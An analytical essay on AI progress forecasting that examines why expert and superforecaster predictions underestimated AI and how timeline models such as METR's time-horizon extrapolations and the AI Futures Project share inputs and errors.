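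This objection applies to the forecasts about the Millennium Prize problems and the Olympiad, and to the panel's forecasts for the end of 2026. AI has already exceeded some of those forecasts. Others may turn out too high, but nobody can count those until the year ends. Company leaders' bold predictions have the reverse problem, because their short deadlines have already passed and the failures are easy to collect.

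Questions about a fixed date that has passed avoid this difficulty, because they can be scored whatever the outcome. The table contains eleven such forecasts of test scores, counting each of the tournament's three tests once. Seven were too low, two were about right and two were too high. This still suggests a bias toward underestimating progress, but a much weaker one than the Millennium Prize problems would suggest.

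Both high forecasts were for SWE-bench Verified, where AI had already reached 72%. The AI Digest's readers forecast 88%, so the outcome could have been at most 12 points higher than their forecast, but it could have been 16 points lower even if AI made no progress. The score on FrontierMath had been 2% a few weeks earlier, which left far more room for the outcome to exceed the forecast. Organizers usually choose tests that are still hard for AI, because there is little to forecast about easier ones, so their questions leave more room for underestimates than for overestimates.

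People who write about the results make a further selection when they decide which ones to report. The Forecasting Research Institute gives figures for four AI results, although the 38 settled questions also covered other indicators of AI progress. Todd compares forecasts with what happened and includes several personal forecasts. In three of Todd's five formal forecasts, the outcome fell within the stated range, while the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred.

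### One surprise or many?

The forecasts in the table also overlap. MATH and MMLU appear in both Steinhardt's project and the tournament, FrontierMath appears in both the readers' survey and the expert panel, and revenue appears in three places. At least one forecaster joined both Hypermind and the tournament, and another cited Steinhardt's early results during the tournament as a reason not to underestimate progress on MATH.

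Even scores on different tests tend to rise together, since a better model usually does better on most of them. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five tests in the readers' survey are quite strongly correlated and may partly measure a single underlying ability.

The tournament forecasts give a measure of how much this matters. Suppose the superforecasters' four probabilities are the chances of AI doing at least as well as it did. If the four results were independent, the chance of all four would be 9.3% × 7.2% × 20.1% × 2.3%, or about 1 in 32,000, which would make the forecast almost indefensible. But if all four depended on the general pace of AI progress, and any pace fast enough to produce the least likely result also produced the others, the chance would be 2.3%, or 1 in 43. For the experts, the same calculations give 1 in 500 and 1 in 12.

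The truth must lie somewhere between these extremes. At the dependent end, the experts' record is what one would expect from a sensible group that met with one fairly unlikely turn of events. Many of the table's thirteen minus signs could in principle come from that one turn of events, so their number is weaker evidence of bias than it seems. The forecasts were wrong either way, but this possible dependence makes it harder to know how much to correct the next ones.

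### Why a test score is not a milestone date

The same error in a forecast score can correspond to a small or a large error in timing. AI went from 40% on FrontierMath to 94% in about nine months, and at that pace a forecast that is 20 points too low may be only a few months behind. Todd forecast 97% for 2030, but AI reached a score close to that in September 2026, more than three years earlier. Todd also admits overlooking that progress from 2% to 4% can be as large a step as progress from 10% to 20%.

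Benchmark scores also depend on testing choices that have little to do with AI's abilities. In the summer of 2023, GPT-4 scored 84.3% on MATH when it could write and run code, compared with the 69.6% that Steinhardt had counted, and readers argued over whether running code should be allowed. OSWorld's developers changed most of its tasks midway through the forecast year. The RE-Bench outcome comes from one model on five of the seven problems, so a forecast that was accurate might have been too low if someone had tested a better model.

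High scores on problems with known answers may be a poor guide to performance on open ones. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that in the autumn of 2026 AI could solve about 90% of well-defined research problems in mathematics, based on the hardest part of FrontierMath. The makers of FrontierMath also keep a list of 49 originally unsolved problems. By that autumn, ten had been solved, five by AI alone and five by people working with AI. Someone who had forecast the 90% figure perfectly would still have had to guess how many of the 49 would be solved, and when a Millennium Prize problem would be solved.

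So far, accuracy at forecasting test scores has not helped identify whose forecasts of the most important milestones to trust. In the readers' survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate on the tests as people who expected them later. The readers' accuracy therefore doesn't favor their median date of 2030 over much later dates, although the AI Futures Project observes that, taken naively, it puts the world on course for 2030. In the tournament, accuracy on the settled questions had almost no correlation with how much risk people saw from AI or anything else by 2100.

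## Why do experts and superforecasters make the same errors about AI?

AI experts and superforecasters have both mostly expected too little progress in AI, despite their different training. Murphy and colleagues also found that the two groups on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) largely agree, and that computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists give much the same forecasts.

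In the spring of 2026 the panel forecast AI's impact on society by 2040 on a scale that runs up to 10. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, the level of electricity, and 24% to level 9, the level of agriculture. Superforecasters gave these levels 34% and 23%.

Both groups may have relied on the same evidence or made the same assumptions about the trend. The wording of the questions, a number they saw beforehand or their discussions with each other may also have influenced them. Researchers can often show easily that all the forecasters were exposed to the same influence, but showing that it changed their forecasts is much harder because that usually takes an experiment in which some people get one version and the rest get another.

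### The same evidence

Some of the evidence respondents shared turned out to be wrong. When LEAP's organizers asked what share of American work hours generative AI would assist, they showed every respondent a starting figure of 2% from an economics working paper. A later version of the paper put the share between 1.6% and 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1%.

Todd reports a forecast of 4% for the end of 2025, apparently in answer to the same question. The outcome was 5.7%. The forecast is two points above the old starting figure of 2%, or double it, but slightly below the corrected figure of 4.1%. Adding two points to 4.1% would have given 6.1%, which is nearly right, while doubling it would have given 8.2%, which is too high. The old figure probably explains part of the miss, but we can't tell how much without a group of forecasters who saw the corrected one.

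The influence of other shared evidence is harder to trace. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares three surveys of AI researchers by AI Impacts. One question asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The pooled date for a 50% chance moved only from 2061 to 2060 between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, but by autumn 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it was 2047. Forecasts for 32 narrower tasks became only one year earlier on average, and eleven of them became later. This makes it harder to attribute the larger shift to news that thousands of researchers had seen, though that is the obvious explanation.

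LEAP's organizers asked the same people the same question about AI's impact nine months apart. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which narrowed the gap between the groups. Individual forecasts varied more, with 15% of participants raising theirs by more than one level and 11% lowering theirs by more than one.

Forecasters can also pick up the same arguments from the same community. But effective altruism, a movement whose members often discuss risks from AI, is unlikely to be the source of the error that experts and superforecasters shared. About 42% of the experts in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a passage quoted in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Yet the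 superforecasters underestimated AI by more than the experts did.

### A compromise between two trends

AI had been improving faster since 2024, but in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last. Todd often chose a forecast about halfway between the older trend and the newer one. AI kept to the faster trend, so these forecasts were too low.

Suppose AI can complete tasks that take a person one hour. On the older trend, this length doubles every year and reaches 4 hours after two years. On the newer trend, it doubles every six months and reaches 16 hours in the same period. A forecaster who thinks the two trends equally likely might choose 10 hours, which minimizes the expected squared error. If the faster trend continues, that forecast is 6 hours too low, and so is the average forecast of a hundred people who reason the same way.

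The compromise was reasonable, so the error is hard to interpret. If AI had returned to the older trend, the same hundred people would have overestimated by 6 hours. They could therefore have all missed by chance, rather than because of a lasting tendency to underestimate AI. But Todd admits giving too little weight to the possibility that progress would speed up further, which looks more like a bias.

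Todd's other mistake was to read benchmark scores on the wrong scale. Suppose a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months. Adding two percentage points every six months gives a forecast of 10% after another year and a half, while doubling every six months gives 32%. The doubling has to stop before 100%, but while scores are low the two methods soon give very different forecasts. Todd says the forecasts made after correcting both mistakes at the end of 2025 were more accurate.

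Todd's third assumption was that in mathematics there might be a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. This helps explain the 7% chance given to AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027.

Todd's account describes only his own reasoning. Most of the panel gave lower forecasts than he did on FrontierMath and the time horizon, so many plausibly leaned even further toward the older trend. There is a little evidence about what superforecasters assumed. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that people skeptical about AI risk tend to see change as gradual. Superforecasters in the tournament were on the skeptical side. On average, they estimated a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, compared with 3% among AI experts. LEAP's participants have written 1.7 million words explaining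 their forecasts, so researchers could check how many made the same compromise as Todd.

### The wording of the questions

The evidence on the effect of wording is much better, because AI Impacts ran an experiment. In the 2023 survey, half of the respondents gave the year by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being reached. The other half gave the chance of reaching it within a fixed number of years. For machines that can do every task, the pooled forecast reached a 50% chance after 17 years in the first version and 34 years in the second, although someone with consistent beliefs should give matching answers to both.

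Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, shows that the typical answer also changed, so the gap does not come only from a few extreme answers. The table gives the median answers to the question about every task and to a similar question about every occupation.

| Question | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| How many years until the chance is 50%? | 20 years | 70 years |
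| What is the chance within 10 years? | 10% | 0% |
| What is the chance within 20 years? | 30% | 2% |

Respondents who chose the year gave a median of 20 years for a 50% chance of automating all tasks. Among those asked for the chance by a named year, the median was only 30% at 20 years and didn't reach 50% until 40 years. For retail salespeople, the median respondent gave a 50% chance by 2043 when the survey named the year, but about 85% of those who chose the year put the 50% point at 2043 or earlier. The typical answer clearly changed with the question, but each person saw only one version, so we don't know how far any individual's answer would have moved.

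The difference between tasks and occupations is larger but less clear. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. But Grace and colleagues note that only the task question told respondents to assume science would continue without major disruption. Before the occupation question, respondents also had to think about truck drivers, surgeons, salespeople and AI researchers, and name a job that machines would take over late. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further away.

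Question wording had a larger effect than some differences in background. Respondents who had gone to university in Asia expected machines that can do every task 11 years earlier than other respondents did, while changing how the question asked about dates shifted forecasts by 17 years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) had already reported this effect in every question about dates in the 2016 survey. The researchers averaged the results from the two wordings because nobody knew which was more accurate.

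LEAP's experts and superforecasters answer identically worded questions, which may partly explain why the two groups agree.

### Forecasting the panel's own opinion

LEAP uses "AGI" to mean AI that outperforms professionals, and asks when most of its panel will agree that such AI exists. The organizers can score the answers by polling the panel, even if people still disagree about what counts as AGI.

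A forecast of when the panel will accept that AGI has arrived can differ from a forecast of when it arrives. Someone who expects AGI in 2040, and thinks colleagues will need five years to accept it, should answer 2045. If most respondents expect such a delay, the median answer will be later than the date they expect AGI to arrive. Respondents also have a reason to consider what their colleagues think, which could make their answers less independent. Both effects are plausible, but the published medians don't show how large they are.

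A similar LEAP question led to a dispute. In 2025, respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. They estimated what percentage of panelists at the end of 2030 would choose each one as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. The panel's report originally presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the probability of rapid progress differs from the share of the panel expected to choose "rapid". Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The expert should then expect 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%, of the panel to choose "rapid". If an expert with the same view of the panel answered 23%, that would imply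 a belief that rapid progress had only about a 4% chance.

Many respondents may have missed the distinction between the chance of rapid progress and the share of the panel. The question and its descriptions filled more than three pages, and one superforecaster, David Mathers, said he had misread it. Some people may have given the chance and others the share, so their average has no clear meaning.

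The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid". The institute defended the question because its answers can be scored, and argued that the problem had little effect on the report's five main findings. titotal accepted that the criticism concerned one question out of 18, but had wanted to know what the experts themselves believed. As one remedy, titotal suggested asking for both the chance of rapid progress and a forecast of the panel's answer.

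Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the mistake, also objected that even the "slow" description included household robots that could load a dishwasher, which Bouchard thought very unlikely by 2030. Calling this slow might lead people to expect more progress than they otherwise would.

### Numbers that people start from

An anchor can shift people's estimates even when they know about it. Jørgensen tested this at a seminar for software professionals. After explaining how arbitrary numbers affect judgment, he asked some of them whether they had written more than 1 line of code per hour on their last project, and the others whether they had written fewer than 200. He warned them that the question was meant to mislead, and then asked for their actual productivity. Those who had seen the low number estimated 12.4 lines per hour on average, while those who had seen the high number estimated 35.2.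 A third group, which had received no explanation or warning, was affected even more.

*An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software Developers* (Shepperd, Mair and Jørgensen) analyzed the same task with 410 developers, 118 of whom had first attended a two-to-three-hour workshop on biases in judgment. To keep the comparison fair, the analysis left out three countries where either everyone or nobody had attended.

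| Group | Median after the low anchor | Median after the high anchor |
|---|---|---|
| No workshop | 10 lines per hour | 100 lines per hour |
| Workshop | 10 lines per hour | 30 lines per hour |

The workshop reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Differences between companies may explain part of the improvement, because the researchers didn't assign developers to the workshop at random. They did assign the anchors at random, so the difference between 10 and 100 lines is hard to explain except by anchoring.

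AI forecasters see many numbers that could anchor their forecasts, including the current record on a test, the last survey's median date and LEAP's 2% for work hours. But no published experiment seems to have tested whether seeing an AI forecast anchors people's own forecasts. In a simple version, researchers would show half of a panel the survey date of 2047 and the other half the date of 2116, then ask everyone for a forecast.

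The closest evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which asked members of the public about human extinction. Estimates given as odds, such as 1 in 1,000, were about a million times lower than those given as percentages. The odds format may have anchored respondents, but so may the examples of unlikely events that came with it. An employee of the institute thought tournament participants would be less affected, because experts had mostly formed their views beforehand and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but software professionals also had experience of the work they were judging.

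### How people can disagree and still share an error

LEAP's experts disagree a great deal, but this does not show that they think independently or that their errors will cancel. A quarter of them expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in most of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected less than 10%.

Murphy and colleagues found that 49% of the variation came from each expert's own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between experts. They calculated this by combining the experts' probability distributions into one, without any outcomes, so it can't show whether the errors will cancel.

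A similar split arises if one expert expects a test score of 30% and another expects 70%, each with a standard deviation of 20 points. The variance within each expert's forecast is 20², or 400. The variance between the experts is also 400, because each central forecast lies 20 points from their average. This half-and-half split depends only on the forecasts, so it is the same whatever the actual score is. If the score turns out to be 50%, the experts err in opposite directions and their average is exactly right. If it turns out to be 94%, both are too low and their average misses by 44 points.

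Something like this happened with FrontierMath. The median expert on the panel expected AI to score 75% by 2030, and only about 23% of the experts gave a median forecast of 90% or more. AI reached 94% in September 2026. The experts disagreed widely, but roughly three quarters of them forecast a lower score for 2030 than AI reached in 2026.

Respondents to the AI Impacts survey disagreed widely, but the wording of the question also had a common influence on their answers. When asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of machines that can do every task, the middle 70% gave answers from 7 to 50 years. A different wording moved the typical forecast from 20 years to 40. Respondents may also have underestimated how much they disagreed. When asked how far their view of the date differed from the typical AI researcher's, 44% answered "not much" and only 10% "a lot".

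### Debate that changed few minds

Participants in the 2022 tournament had many chances to correct or spread each other's mistakes. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through four stages over four months. The organizers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that helped others forecast better.

The experts and superforecasters read each other's arguments and could earn money by persuading each other, but few changed their minds, even among the most active participants. At the end, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster gave 1%.

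Participants offered several explanations in the comments on the tournament's announcement. One suspected that team loyalty had made people stubborn. Another thought written comments were a poor way to discuss such complicated subjects and would have preferred calls. A third recalled waiting more than a week for replies, by which time the original reasoning had faded from memory, and feeling no connection to a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Many people also dropped out, at rates that one commenter put at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, so much of the expertise was gone before the debate ended.

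The web company's employees could remind each other of forgotten activities, but the tournament's participants mostly had to argue about whether to expect an unprecedented event, which is harder to settle with a reminder.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a smaller attempt to find the source of the disagreement, held in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were skeptical. The two groups were closer on a question that covered a longer period and a broader range of harms. The skeptics gave a 30% chance that AI would seriously harm humanity within a thousand years, for example by causing a large fall in population, and the worried group gave 40%. So the groups seem to have disagreed partly about how soon such harm might come.

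Discussion is unlikely to be the main reason experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI, because so few people changed their forecasts during the tournament. Most of the error probably predated the discussion. Debate also had little chance of correcting it, because participants who were very worried about AI and those who were least worried gave surprisingly similar forecasts on 45 shorter-term questions, which left them little to argue about regarding the near future.

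## Are forecasts from different models of AI progress independent?

People rarely list every assumption behind a forecast, but they have to write most of them down to build an explicit model. We can therefore trace where each model's numbers come from and see which models would share errors.

### A trend, a threshold and a bend

Most explicit timeline models combine a measured trend in AI's abilities, the level on that trend that would count as reaching the milestone, and an assumption about whether the trend will speed up or slow down before then.

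*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, defined as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The forecast extrapolates METR's 80% time horizon, which then stood at about 1.5 hours. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that the horizon was doubling every four months and would have to reach one working year, or about 2,000 hours. That requires about 10.4 doublings, which would take three and a half years, until autumn 2029.

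Kokotajlo's median date was mid-2028, more than a year earlier, and the project's model allows progress to speed up. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the same 10.4 doublings take only 27 months, until about June 2028. The real model is far more complicated, but the example shows that a modest speed-up can move the date by more than a year.

The other two parts matter as well. Kokotajlo had earlier thought the horizon would have to reach three years, which adds about six months if there is no bend. He had also put the doubling time at 5.5 months, which adds sixteen months. The bend can matter even more. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that the project's December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than its previous model, largely because it includes a smaller speedup of research from AI before then.

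Other forecasters extend the same METR trend. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) assumed a doubling time of 170 days and estimated that AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years.

### How METR measures the time horizon

When professionals have done a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times as its human time. Each AI attempts every task six times. In a simple form, the curve that METR fits to the results is:

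chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% time horizon, and k measures how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 4 hours and k is 1, the AI has a 50% chance of success on a four-hour task and an 80% chance on a one-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is therefore one hour.

The human times are much less certain for long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its task collection in January, it had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and the other 26 times were estimates. For these tasks, the trend behind many AI forecasts therefore depends on effort estimates. If these are too low, as estimates for large software projects tend to be, AI can do longer tasks than METR reports.

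An error of this kind changes the horizon much more than its growth rate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data and found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. With a doubling time of four months, a factor of 2.3 moves a forecast date by about five months, in the same direction for every model that uses these horizons with a fixed threshold.

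The choice of tasks has a larger effect on the trend. When METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Over 10.4 doublings, that is a difference of about a year.

It's also unclear whether every doubling of the time horizon is an equal step. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

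In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. AI did less well on tasks where success depends on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Forecasters who extend the trend to AI that replaces researchers have to assume that AI's judgment will catch up, and an error in that assumption would affect all their forecasts.

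### Three anchors in one model

By August 2026, the AI Futures Project wanted to rely less on the time horizon. Lifland and colleagues explained that nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree strongly about how far the trend will bend. The project therefore added two other measures, revenue and coding uplift. Coding uplift is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it.

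The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The table shows how the date changes with the present uplift if the other two estimates stay the same.

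| Present uplift | Where the number comes from | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2 | High end of the same study | Spring 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | Autumn 2027 |

METR thought its figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part in a study that might make them work without it. Anthropic staff's estimates are probably too high. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) said that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and question framing.

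Coding uplift added new information, since it measures people at work rather than AI on test tasks. But some of the inputs to Kokotajlo's forecast were other forecasters' opinions. Although the surveys implied a doubling time of two to four months, he chose five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher. Greenblatt's private estimate also informed the figure of 2 for present uplift. If Kokotajlo's forecast agrees with theirs, that is partly because he used their opinions to make it.

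Revenue probably provided the most independent information, because customers' payments don't depend on METR's tasks or on how productive engineers feel. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. This acceleration depends heavily on Anthropic, which had been growing tenfold a year while OpenAI grew three- to fourfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share increased. Forecasters also still have to guess how much revenue an Automated Coder would correspond to.

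The three measures gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues called a somewhat encouraging sign. But each measure only sets the same number in the same model, the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) that an Automated Coder will need. Their agreement supports that number but doesn't test the rest of the model, which all three versions share.

The people using the model disagreed more. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. All three used the same model and three measures, so the differences came from how they weighted the measures and set the other parameters.

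### One report about one company

Less than three months later, they all moved their dates earlier, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data.

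Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. A chart from the report, reproduced in 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article, shows models gaining about 15 points a year before October 2025 and 29 afterwards, a 1.9-fold increase (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave increases of 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold, and including other developers' models gave 1.4-fold. METR also guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the current speedup.

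Outsiders can't check much of this. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. If METR chose the wrong interpretation, other forecasters would find it hard to notice.

### Six methods and their inputs

Lifland and colleagues calculated in November that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Simple arithmetic gives about the same figure, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is roughly 0.7. They then forecast the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in six ways. Three methods extend the trends described earlier: research taste (judgment about which experiments to run), labor uplift (how much faster staff say they work with AI) and the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation, which the company has published as a graph. The other three work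 as follows:

- Each extra point on the capabilities index seems to add more uplift than the last. Extending this increase gives one date if staff's reports are accurate, and an earlier one if AI automated nothing important until a year ago.
- A toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson assumes that AI can keep accelerating its own progress through better software alone. It predicts superintelligence in about a year, so the superhuman researcher has to arrive before then.
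- The filtered AI Futures Model simulates many possible futures and keeps only those in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026.

The table shows where the inputs come from. "Through METR" means that a method uses METR's findings. Those findings drew on extensive non-public data from Anthropic, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

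| Method | Predicted arrival | Uses METR's report? | Uses Anthropic's own data or self-reports? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research-taste extrapolation | July or September 2027 | Yes, for the recent pace | Through METR |
| Labor uplift | Mid-2028 | Not for the speedup | Yes, apparently staff's reports |
| Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 | No | Yes, the company's graph |
| Uplift per capability point | July or December 2027 | Yes, for the speedup to be explained | Yes, for the December date |
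| Davidson's toy model | Sometime in 2027 | Probably, for the current pace | Probably through METR |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | February 2027 | Yes, for the 1.7-fold speedup | Through METR |

The six methods therefore rely on something closer to two sources than six. Both sources concern Anthropic: one is METR's estimate of the speedup, and the other is what the company and its staff report about their own work.

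Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much faster researchers would have to work for overall progress to double. More computing power accounts for part of progress, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. Cotra then assumed that research depends equally on labor and on computing power for experiments, so doubling research output with the same computers takes four times the labor, and tripling it takes nine times. New ideas also become harder to find, which raised the estimate to about 10. This can be compared with the figure of about 12 that Anthropic's staff informally reported.

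The match is mildly reassuring. If staff had reported an uplift of 2, that would have cast doubt on either METR's estimate or the theory. But if labor counts half as much as computing power, the same doubling or tripling takes 8 to 27 times the labor, even before ideas become harder to find. Because the theory allows such a wide range, a match with 12 isn't very surprising.

### What if METR's estimate is wrong?

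The speedup that AI causes depends on both of METR's numbers. To calculate it, the table multiplies the extra growth by AI's share of that growth and adds one.

| Growth compared with the earlier rate | If AI causes 50% of the speedup | If AI causes 80% of the speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.05 | 1.08 |
| 1.4 | 1.20 | 1.32 |
| 1.9 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 2.9 | 1.95 | 2.52 |

If 1.4 is correct, AI speeds up progress by about a third, not by 70%, and the research-taste method would give a later date. As a rough illustration, suppose research taste rises in step with the index. At 29 points a year, the index gains 24 points in the ten months from November 2026 to September 2027. At 1.4 times the old rate, or 21 points a year, the same gain takes fourteen months, until January 2028. At 1.1 times the old rate, it takes until spring 2028.

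The filtered model would change more. Without the filter, it goes back to the August forecasts, in which Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave a 50% chance that a superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029. The model's date would move from February 2027 to roughly the end of 2028. The date from Davidson's model and the July date for uplift per capability point would probably move later too.

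Two methods would keep their dates, late 2027 for Anthropic's automation levels and mid-2028 for labor uplift, but both depend on Anthropic's own reports. If its staff overstate uplift minus one by a factor of three, and that quantity doubles every five months, correcting the error moves the labor uplift date back by eight months, to a later date. If METR and the staff are both too optimistic, all six dates are likely to be too early, and averaging them won't remove the shared error.

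The August forecasts give some reason to suspect that METR's report is mistaken. Under even the most aggressive of the project's models, the chance of a speedup of 1.7 or more in November 2026 was less than 4%. Suppose the chance really was 4%, and that METR would report such a speedup 80% of the time if it was happening. METR's report then raises the chance to only 25% if METR would report such a speedup 10% of the time when it wasn't happening, or to about 63% if it would do so 2% of the time. The filtered model discards every future that doesn't match the report, which amounts to assuming that METR can't be wrong.

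But the August models may deserve less trust than METR. Lifland and colleagues treated the surprise as a sign that their model had been wrong and looked for the cause, without reaching a firm conclusion. One plausible cause is the assumption they adopted in December 2025 that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. All three forecasters used that model, so they also shared whatever error it contained.

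Evidence from other companies would help more than another calculation with the same figures. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's data with what OpenAI and Google report about AI's work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Real research tasks are messier than METR's, so the figures don't contradict its measurements. But if AI has to handle messy tasks before it can replace researchers, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about five doublings, or a year and a half at 3.6 months per doubling. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted, which would make the delay longer.

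The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has a different objection to extending Anthropic's automation graph. AI now writes almost all the code at many companies, yet they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. He expects people to remain a bottleneck in research too, because they will do the work that nobody can specify as a task. The highest automation level on Anthropic's graph was still at 0%. If Narayanan is right, the curves could continue as predicted without producing a superhuman researcher in 2027.

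### An earlier set of models

Timeline models used to share fewer inputs. Epoch AI reviewed five models that forecast transformative or general AI, as they stood in late 2022. Its staff also weighted each model by how much they trusted it.

| Model | What it extrapolates | Median | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Computing power needed to match a brain or evolution | 2052 | 0.50 |
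| Semi-informative priors | How long researchers have tried without success | After 2100 | 0.28 |
| Phase transitions | How often the economy has moved to a much faster kind of growth | After 2100 | 0.16 |
| Insights | The share of necessary discoveries already made | After 3000 | 0.03 |
| Whole brain emulation | Progress toward scanning and simulating a brain | 2064 | 0.03 |

These models had very different starting points, and their medians were centuries apart, while the November 2026 methods differ by less than a year and a half. Closer agreement is natural now that forecasters have far more evidence and expect the milestone much sooner. But the agreement should count for less than it would have in 2022, because the inputs overlap much more.

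The pooled forecast from five models was a 27% chance by 2050. Biological anchors gave 47% and had half the weight, so it accounted for about 23 of the 27 percentage points.

Epoch AI also reviewed five forecasts by people and groups. One was Cotra's personal forecast of 2040, which came from Cotra's own biological anchors model with updated inputs. Another was by the writer Holden Karnofsky, who drew on several of the models. These two had 29% of the weight among the five. Epoch AI pooled the models and the people separately and noted that people may already use the models in their forecasts. Combining all ten would have counted biological anchors at least twice. The weights could not correct for this, because staff judged how trustworthy each forecast was, not how much it overlapped with the others.

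Forecasters have continued to build on existing models. METR (2026) says in its February progress report that one of its researchers had published a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. The people involved also overlap, since Davidson wrote both the semi-informative priors model and the toy model in the November update, and Cotra now works at METR.

### When a shared input is worth having

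Modelers have a good reason to use the same input if it's much better than the alternatives. Suppose each of six models has an error variance of 1, of which 0.6 comes from a shared input and 0.4 from the model's own structure. Their mean has an expected squared error of 0.6 + 0.4/6, or about 0.67. Six separate inputs with independent errors would give an equally accurate mean if each had an error variance of 3.6, six times that of the shared input. Sharing is therefore better if the typical error of the separate inputs is more than about 2.4 times that of the shared one.

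METR may well meet that standard. Its staff had weeks of access to data that no independent modeler could see, and an outsider's guess about Anthropic's pace could easily be 2.4 times as far off as METR's. Using METR's estimate in four of the six methods may therefore be sensible, even though it makes agreement between the methods less informative.

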